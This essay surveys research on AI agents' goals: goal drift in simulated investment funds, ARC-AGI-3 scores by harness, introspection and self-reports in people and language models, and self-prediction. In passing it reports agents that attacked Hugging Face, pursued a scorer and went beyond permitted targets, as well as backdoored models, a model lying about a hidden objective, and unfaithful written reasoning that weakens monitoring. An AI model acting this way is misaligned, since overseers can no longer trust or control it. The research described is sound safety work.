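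An agent can also keep its goal but forget its progress. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because of a mismatched length setting. The agents repeated work they had finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents had to continue from summaries of tasks that an agent had previously completed. Claude Opus 5 finished the most, at 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Some of these failures may be chance, since an agent that completes a task once won't necessarily complete it every time.

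### Goal drift over long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as a task goes on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes it from a fall in accuracy, where the agent pursues the same goal less well. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one form of drift in which a temporary subgoal takes over, as when an agent keeps searching for information it has already found. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the later context no longer contains the goal, as in Chen's experiment, and cases where the goal is still there but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns.

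Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in agents whose context still contained the goal. The agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and every purchase helped one goal and harmed the other. They received news stories and emails that put pressure on them to pursue the other goal, but no order to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that served the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

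Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to make money first, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and switch once the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. Its only error was that it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. All the models were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

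To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the models were copying their earlier behaviour. If so, an agent with dozens of profitable purchases in its context makes another because that is the most likely continuation, much as a cloned policy may repeat an expert's last action. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also can't trade, so it gets the maximum drift score whether or not it has adopted the rival goal.

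Newer models did better in the original test, where Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, typically recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. When the task was to order a queue of patients in a simulated emergency department, most models recovered fully, so inherited drift depends a good deal on the setting.

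Another of their experiments changed almost nothing but the goal. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal and left the record of its past actions in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. In the models that didn't switch, the earlier actions had more influence than the new goal, even though the prompt stated it in readable text.

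Nobody seems to have published results from these experiments for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers models from September 2026, but it measures changes in an agent's manner during long coding sessions, which can happen without a change of goal. Opus 5's manner changed the most among the new models tested, and GPT-6's hardly changed.

### ARC-AGI-3

In all these experiments, someone told the agent what counted as success. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, withheld that information in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no words or familiar symbols. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The player has to discover what these controls do and what ends a level. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

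To score a level, the number of actions a human took is divided by the number the agent took, and the result is squared. The human figure comes from a middle-ranking player among those who finished the level. If that player took 10 actions and the agent took 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%, and with 100 actions it scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. An agent that completed only the first three levels of a five-level game, each with twice the human number of actions, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15 = 10%.

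This scoring penalizes blind search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview of the benchmark in which a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, and the number of actions only broke ties. The full version stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not complete them all. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (the figure in the April revision of the paper). In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that passes the game's screens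 to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, and it works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The 62.7% is therefore the figure to compare with other models' Standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Retained reasoning and compaction had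 already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

No higher score on the Standard harness seems to have appeared since. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score shows about goals

Astra's score is good evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar win condition. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which rules out trying moves at random. With the Standard harness, it kept notes in a compact shorthand on the rules it had found and its unfinished plans. The model uses these notes, and a person can read them to see its current aims. The Provider Adapter's higher scores depend partly on reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so an observer can learn less from them about how the model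 represents its goal.

ARC Prize describes this ability as goal-setting and refers to the agent's "own intrinsic drive". But every model's prompt contains "Your goal is to win", so the model only has to find out what winning means in each game. This is closer to goal recognition without a list of candidate goals than to choosing a goal. The games are also deterministic and have fixed endings, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the open-endedness of the real world.

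A simple addition to the test would be to give a model a new goal once it has learned a game, such as finishing in exactly 30 moves or avoiding a win for as long as possible. A model that represents its goal separately from its knowledge of the game should be able to change its play at once, like a person who switches goals in Frostbite.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether an agent will give up a goal it can't achieve, because every game has a solution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such guarantee, and many kept going after concluding that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures for one kind of task,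 and they measure only whether the model stays within its limits. A model could do that while still working towards a goal it ought to drop.

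## Getting an agent to say why it acted

People and language models have no record of their goals that an observer can read, but the observer can ask them why they acted. They nearly always answer, and the answer usually sounds sensible. Such an answer is a self-report, which is anything a system says about its own goals, reasons or tendencies. Finding out whether a self-report is true is much harder than getting one.

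### Causes, plausible reasons and reports

Suppose the office adds a program to the delivery robot that displays a reason for every turn. A simple version looks up the turn in a list of usual reasons, so for a right turn it displays "parcel for room B". A better version copies the reason from the planner's computation. On an ordinary run to room B, both versions display the same correct reason.

Then someone leaves a trolley in the left-hand corridor when the parcel is for room A, so the planner sends the robot right and through the back passage. The simpler program still displays "parcel for room B", while the better one displays "left corridor blocked".

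The trolley caused the robot to turn right, because without it the robot would have gone left. The answer "Parcel for room B" gives a plausible reason, because it would explain a right turn to anyone watching. The answer "Left corridor blocked" is a report drawn from the cause, because the trolley produced both the turn and the answer. Plausible reasons are often true, so a correct answer doesn't show that the cause of the action also produced the answer.

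Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply a similar standard, counting a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it, the model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. In the last step it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. It was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

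They accept another case as genuine. An older Gemini model correctly estimated that its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was "relatively low". It reasoned from the predictable style of its recent answers, which the setting had influenced. (The model did not answer the same question accurately when the setting was high.) But anyone reading its recent answers could have made the same estimate, so the model showed no privileged access, which is knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same records would lack.

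An experimenter can test for all this as follows:

1. Plant a cause, or measure one, and check against a control group that it changes what the agent does.
2. Ask the agent for its reason.
3. Compare the answer with the measured effect.
4. Give an observer the same records and see whether he answers just as well.

### People who name the wrong cause

Psychologists used this procedure on people long before anyone could try it on a language model. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

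In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Over eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

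When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To check these answers, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pair had influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students name Tide after learning the pair, compared with 10 of 100 who didn't learn it. The pair then influenced about ten students. If 15 report an influence, the ratio is 150% and at least five are wrong. The actual ratios ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, while for others far more students reported an influence than had been influenced.

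People also credit causes that did nothing. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew didn't help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

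Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their actions from general theories about what causes what. If so, outsiders should give much the same explanations, and people who had only read a description of an experiment did make predictions very like the mistaken reports of those who took part. On this account, people are right about why they acted when the real cause is also an obvious one.

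The experiments don't establish that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about the effects were no better. Shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In the word-pair experiment, if the pair doubles the number of people who say "Tide", half of those who say it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may be the true reason, and the experimenter can't tell which people they are.

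### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to check individual answers. They asked 120 people to point to the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why he or she had chosen it.

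Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the real ones. Some gave a reason that fitted only the face they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so it couldn't have been why they made their choice. But a few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice.

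Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*) suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They ran two experiments with a total of 64 people, showing the pictures on a computer and measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person mentioned the swap. Participants also often failed to report swaps they had detected.

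They call this conclusive evidence, which seems too strong. A wider pupil shows that something registered, but the person may not have known what it was. Also, in the first experiment only 11 people had pupil data for swaps they didn't report. Even if they are right, the explanations are no more reliable, because someone who sees the swap and politely praises the wrong picture is still giving a reason that didn't cause the choice.

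The card trick also gives people misleading evidence when they have to answer. It shows that they will build an explanation from what is in front of them, but their explanations might be more accurate without the false evidence.

### People who know what mattered to them

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured the causes of people's choices without deceiving them. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size and traffic for homes or plot and dialogue for films. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

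The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the homes studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had weighed them all or taken a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

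The researchers then showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer according to how accurately they inferred the weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films (calculated from the published differences). The participants, who were not paid for accuracy, did better, at 0.80 and 0.57.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain why people accurately report the importance of size and traffic, since these are obvious reasons for choosing a home, but not why an observer who has seen every choice is less accurate. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is a plausible explanation. People may instead be using what they knew about themselves before the experiment, such as that they have always hated traffic. Morris and colleagues found that observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging did no better,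 but this doesn't rule out prior self-knowledge, since two people of the same age and background can still differ about traffic.

The experimenters also told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, while the shoppers received no such instruction. The two sets of results are compatible if people can report the considerations they consciously weighed but miss influences they never considered, such as the position of the stockings.

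### Models trained to have a tendency

An experimenter can introduce a known cause of a language model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing a gamble over a guaranteed reward, but never described it. When asked about themselves, the models trained to gamble described themselves as risk-seeking, and those trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

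Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with smaller open models. The questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and one that asked for a rating from 0 to 100. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained to take risks described its tendency correctly in 100% of its answers, and the one trained to write insecure code did so in 82%. The team also trained models to play a game in which the player tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. When asked in various ways which word they wanted to hear, these models gave answers that fitted the secret word about 70% of the time.

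The models could not have learned these facts about themselves from their original training data, because the experimenters created the tendencies afterwards. But the models may have acquired the tendency and the description together. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity was enough to produce the self-descriptions. An internal push towards risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, without examining its own choices. This might still satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition, since the same internal change causes both the behaviour and the report, but it would not be a general ability to examine oneself. When the researchers used the numbers from the gambling model to get reports about insecure code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of the answers were right.

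Describing a tendency also only partly answers the question "why did you do that?". Some of Betley and colleagues' models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes detect that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't output the trigger. Such a model could report the behaviour but be unable to explain why it occurred in a particular case.

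### Hidden preference weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted more detailed causes. They invented 100 characters and gave each one a type of decision to make. For example, Macbeth always chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and picked the option with the higher total of weight × attribute value.

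Suppose Macbeth weighs only two attributes, each measured from 0 to 1, with a weight of −60 for ceiling height and +20 for floor space. A large flat with high ceilings (0.9 for height, 0.8 for space) scores −54 + 16 = −38. A smaller one with low ceilings (0.3 for height, 0.4 for space) scores −18 + 8 = −10, so Macbeth takes it. The random weights were meant to prevent guessing from common sense, and few people would guess this preference that way.

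The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the examples. They used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned, then asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model didn't state a choice in these conversations, so it couldn't infer the weights from one.

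Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters with no planted preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The correlations were:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
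| Weights used and reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reported, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² = 0.29). At 0.74, they account for about 55%. The original models, before fine-tuning, did barely better than chance, so common sense can't explain the reports on planted weights.

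The results for new characters are harder to interpret. A model may use the same general knowledge to choose Valjean's cereal and to say what he cares about. Its choices and reports would then agree even if it had no self-knowledge. Training on reports may also have taught the models how to use the scale, including negative weights.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the best human result, the correlation of about 0.80 for homes, but the comparison is loose because the human participants reported nine weights of their own and the models reported five for each of many invented characters. More importantly, the experiment with models had no observer. A simple statistical program could recover the weights from the same training examples, so the results don't establish privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting,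 and that fine-tuning may have instilled the reports as a side effect.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' answers about their own behaviour with how often they showed that behaviour in tests. On its measure of agreement, a model's own answers scored 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves matched that model's behaviour better, scoring 0.35. This reverses the result of Morris and colleagues' study, in which observers did worse than the person concerned. The models seem to have had a fair idea of how AI systems behave but little knowledge of how they differ from one another. They also rated themselves more favourably than a generic agent, giving estimates for harmful behaviours that were 0.15 lower for themselves.

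### Training for candour

A model may also conceal its reason for acting even when it could report it. Late in 2025, researchers began to train models specifically to admit such things. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit their factual mistakes when asked. The researchers then gave the models a different kind of test, where the instructions contained a hidden harmful objective alongside the user's task, and questioned them about it. They measured how well the questioning revealed the objective using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objectives and false alarms. F1 was 0.98 for the trained models and 0 for the untrained model, which lied about its objective.

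The training therefore carried over from wrong answers to hidden objectives. But the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose what it could read. An objective that training had put in its weights would be a harder test, because the model would first have to detect it.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) adds a confession after the model's main answer, in which the model must report where it fell short of its instructions. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's reward. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on new kinds of cases, including deliberate deception and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. The model often confessed to what its main answer had concealed, and training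 modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

This method depends on a grader that can recognise misconduct, because otherwise a model that falsely denies it also earns the reward. The method also can't make a model confess to a mistake that the model hasn't detected.

Training a model to know itself better seems to generalise less well than training it to disclose what it already knows. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that the gains from tuning did not transfer broadly to other behaviours, and that a tuned model partly described its behaviour before tuning. Training changes the model, so what it learns about its old behaviour may no longer be true by the time it has learned it. Plunkett and colleagues found some transfer, but only to new decisions of the same type. They did not test whether a model that had learned to report how it weighs factors in a decision could also explain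 other behaviour, such as why it refused a request.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because a model generates each word from the words before it, this reasoning can help cause the answer, which an explanation given afterwards cannot do. The reasoning can still leave out other causes.

Experimenters test for omissions in a model's explanation by planting a hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations systematically failed to mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added a hint to the question itself, such as a remark that a professor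 thought the answer was A. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

These models are old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The experiments also measure only what a model mentions without being asked. Plunkett and colleagues point out that, if asked, a model might still be able to report a factor it left out of its reasoning. The students who had learned "ocean-moon" also left out a factor, but asking them about it directly didn't produce reliable answers.

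If a model can omit a hint that changed its answer, a motive's absence from its reasoning is weak evidence that the motive played no part. A stated motive is better evidence that it did play a part, especially if the model then acts on it. METR's investigators read reasoning in which the agents attacking Hugging Face expressed interest in the scorer, and the agents then searched for information about it. The interest was therefore probably real, but the agents may also have had a motive they never wrote down.

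Written reasoning is also more informative on tasks that the model can't do without it. A model that needs twenty steps to plan a break-in has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text. An experimenter can check whether a step mattered by changing it and letting the model continue. If the rest of the plan changes to match, the model was using that step; otherwise, the step may have been a plausible reason that the model didn't use.

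Developers could destroy this evidence by penalising models for writing down bad intentions, because the models might learn to leave the intentions out of the text while still acting on them. According to Plunkett and colleagues, researchers widely consider it unsafe for this reason to train the most advanced models directly on their reasoning. The evidence may be getting weaker anyway, as OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

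## Building an agent that predicts its own next action

An agent's prediction of its own next action, or self-prediction, is easier to check than its explanation of its last action, because an observer can wait and see what it does. The delivery robot could use this prediction to get the right door opened in time or to tell staff which corridor to keep clear. A builder can get the prediction by running a copy of the robot's policy on an imagined situation, reading a plan the robot has already stored, or training a separate model on the robot's own record.

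### Running a copy of the policy

Suppose someone asks at noon which way the robot will turn at three o'clock if it has a parcel for room A and a trolley is blocking the left-hand corridor. The program copies the policy and its memory, gives the copy a description of that situation, and reads the chosen action without sending it to the wheels. The copy responds to everything the policy responds to, including influences nobody has identified, so the method can work for situations that have never occurred.

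Each forecast takes as much computation as the decision itself. To look ten steps ahead, the program has to run the policy ten times and needs a model of how the building changes after each step.

The forecast will be wrong if the imagined situation leaves out something that matters. If it omits that the battery will be at 8% by three o'clock, the copy will set off for room A by the back passage, while the real robot goes to its charger. Random choices also cause errors. If the policy turns left with probability 0.7, a copy that draws its own random numbers will agree with the robot in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Always forecasting "left" would be right in 70%, so the program should read the copy's probabilities instead of taking a single sample.

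A worse problem arises if the policy uses the forecast to choose an action. The copy then needs its own forecast, which requires a second copy, and so on without end. The builder can stop this by giving one copy a fixed guess, but that copy no longer chooses under the same conditions as the robot.

### Reading the stored plan

If the planner has already stored "right at the junction, twelve metres, stop at room B", the program can predict the next action by looking it up, which takes almost no computation. The prediction arguably also reports the action's cause, since the robot will turn right because the plan contains that step.

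The method works only for agents that plan ahead and follow their plans. The plan may also be too coarse to answer the question, for instance if it contains the destination but not the route.

Even a detailed plan becomes less reliable further into the future. If a robot has a 2% chance of having to replan at each step, its original plan will still be in force after ten steps in 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰), and after fifty steps in 36%. Forecasts based on the original plan will be right somewhat more often than this, because a new plan may share steps with the old one. A stored plan predicts a robot's actions less reliably when the robot reconsiders its goals more often.

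### Training a self-model

The builder can also apply behaviour cloning to the robot's own log of states and actions. The resulting self-model can be much smaller than the policy, so it takes less compute to run. Like any predictor trained on past patterns, it may fail in new situations, such as the first time a trolley blocks the corridor. Anyone with the same log could train the same model, so the robot has no advantage over an outside observer in predicting its own actions unless the builder also gives the self-model internal signals that aren't in the log.

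An agent's self-model goes out of date when its policy changes. A language model's self-reports can go out of date in the same way when training changes the model. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains language models to report facts about their own processing, such as which of many specialised sub-networks handled a particular word. He argues that a model trained on out-of-date answers can only learn to reconstruct them from clues in the text, as an outsider would. He therefore recommends taking the answers from the current version of the model.

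Robots have had self-models for two decades, but these are usually models of the body. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University described a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its program knew how many limb parts there were but had to discover how they fitted together:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program generates 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the readings.
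3. It looks for a movement about which the candidates disagree as much as possible.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program uses the new readings to improve the candidates.

After 16 movements, the program used the best model to search for a way of walking forwards, without further trials on the real robot. When part of a leg came off, the robot repeated the cycle, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and found a different gait. Choosing movements for which the models' predictions disagreed led to the correct body plan more often than choosing them at random, with about the same amount of computation.

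Geiping cites several later examples. In one, by Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), a robot arm learned a neural-network model of itself from random movements and used that model to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere.

An engineer can use models like these to predict how the body will move after a given command, but not which command the robot will send. The Cornell robot's gait came from a separate search that started with random behaviours. The engineers ran that search 30 times with the same self-model and obtained 30 gaits. Even a perfect model of the body would not have shown which gait the robot would use. To predict that, they would also have needed to copy the search, including its random starting point.

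### When the forecast changes the action

A robot's forecast of its own turn, unlike an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, can affect the event it predicts if the robot, or someone it has to deal with, sees the forecast beforehand.

Suppose a screen at the junction displays p, the forecast probability that the robot will turn left. People waiting for parcels gather in the corridor it is likely to take, and the robot tends to avoid crowds. Once p is on the screen, the actual chance of a left turn is

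f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If the screen shows 0.8, a crowd gathers on the left and the robot turns left only 32% of the time. Changing the forecast to 0.32 doesn't fix this, because most of the crowd moves away and the chance of a left turn rises to about 0.61. The forecast is self-consistent only if it equals the chance that results from displaying it:

p = 0.8 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.8

p = 0.5.

A value like this is called a fixed point, and here it is the only one. The program could also find it by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the chance it produces, which gives 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, approaching 0.5. That doesn't always work. If f(p) were 1 − p, a forecast starting at 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 would still be a fixed point. In both cases, a forecast of 0.5 is correct but doesn't help someone decide which door to open.

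Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed points in 1954 to argue that a public prediction about people can be correct even if they react to it. Simon's example was an election forecast that leads some voters to switch to the leading candidate or to the underdog. The argument requires f to be continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. The forecast and the outcome must also lie in the same closed range, which is 0 to 1 for a probability. Then f(p) can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1, so the graph starts on or above the line f(p) = p and ends on or below it. Since the graph has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere.

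This guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing f. The builder therefore needs data on how the robot behaves under different forecasts, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

A contrarian robot turns right if the screen predicts "left" and left if it predicts "right", so no definite forecast can be correct. Whether a probability forecast can be correct depends on how the robot responds to it. Suppose the screen shows a probability p that the robot will turn left. If the robot then turns left with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 matches its behaviour. But if it turns right whenever p is at least 0.5 and left otherwise, its actual probability of turning left jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals p, so every probability forecast is wrong.

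*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that full information about a free agent and its situation isn't always enough to predict what the agent will do, even if it doesn't choose at random. The contrarian robot is unpredictable in this way only when it sees the forecast, so someone who kept the forecast hidden from it could still be right every time.

The opposite kind of robot does whatever the screen predicts. Its self-model then gets every definite forecast right, but only because the robot uses the forecast to decide what to do. A builder who rewards an agent for accurate self-prediction should therefore check whether the agent has changed its behaviour to match its forecasts.

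### Can the forecast come before the decision?

A forecast is most useful if it arrives before the decision. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves a limit on such early forecasts. He treats a decision-maker as a program that must answer a yes-or-no question within T steps, where T is fixed in advance but can grow with the length of the program and the question. If the program hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as "no".

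Suppose someone claims to have a forecaster that can work out any program's answer to any question, is always right, and also finishes within T steps. Lloyd's proof, which adapts a method Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965, shows that this is impossible:

1. Give every program a number, so that a number can stand for a program and also serve as a question.
2. Write a new program that takes a number k, runs the forecaster to find out how program k will answer question k, and gives the opposite answer.
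3. The new program only has to reverse the forecaster's answer, so it can also finish in time. It therefore has a number on the list, say 500.
4. Give program 500 the question 500. If the forecaster predicts "yes", the program answers "no", and if the forecaster predicts "no", it answers "yes".

The forecaster is wrong about program 500, which contradicts the claim that it is always right. Program 500 works like the contrarian robot, but it computes the forecast itself. A slower forecaster can still get the answer by taking on the order of T² steps, which is around a million for T = 1,000.

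The limit also applies when a program predicts its own decisions. Lloyd concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than simply deciding. Without a time limit, prediction is even harder, because Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general method can determine whether a program will ever reach a decision.

The proof shows that no method can be right about every decision-maker and every question without sometimes taking longer than the decision-maker. Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proved, for example that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must on average do at least as much computation as we do. But if a robot calculates for an hour and then turns left whatever the result, anyone who knows this can predict the turn at once.

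Lloyd gives himself as an example. He used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order.

Forecasts can therefore still be right most of the time. Lloyd notes that every method must sometimes fail, but that better methods can fail less and less often. The limit also doesn't prevent a forecaster from predicting a simple device such as a thermostat. A copy of the policy running on a faster computer can finish before the original, and a copy that starts at noon has plenty of time to forecast a decision at three o'clock. The builder can measure how often these forecasts are right on typical deliveries. For an office robot, that accuracy matters more than whether a specially constructed question would defeat the forecasts.

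### Can an agent assign probabilities to its own choices?

Some decision theorists object to self-prediction for a different reason. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is currently choosing between. Other people can forecast its choice, and on Levi's view the agent can forecast its own later choices too. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this position against Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

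One of Spohn's arguments assumes that a person's probabilities show in the bets he will accept. If he thinks 45 is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 when it rains, his probability of rain is 0.45. Rabinowicz uses numbers to show why this fails for one's own acts. Suppose a diner prefers tea to coffee by 4 units of value, and someone offers him bets on his ordering coffee. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 would net him 5, which is more than the 4 he gives up by not having tea, so he should take it and order coffee. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would net him only 2, so he should refuse it and order tea. He should accept one bet and refuse the other even though the ratio of price to payout is the same, so no betting rate can serve as his probability of ordering coffee.

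The calculation is right, but it shows only that bets are a bad way to measure this probability. The offer gives the diner a reason to change his order, much as the screen gave people a reason to change corridors. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek points out that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if someone had promised him a million dollars for it. That wouldn't mean he had no probability for falling asleep before the offer.

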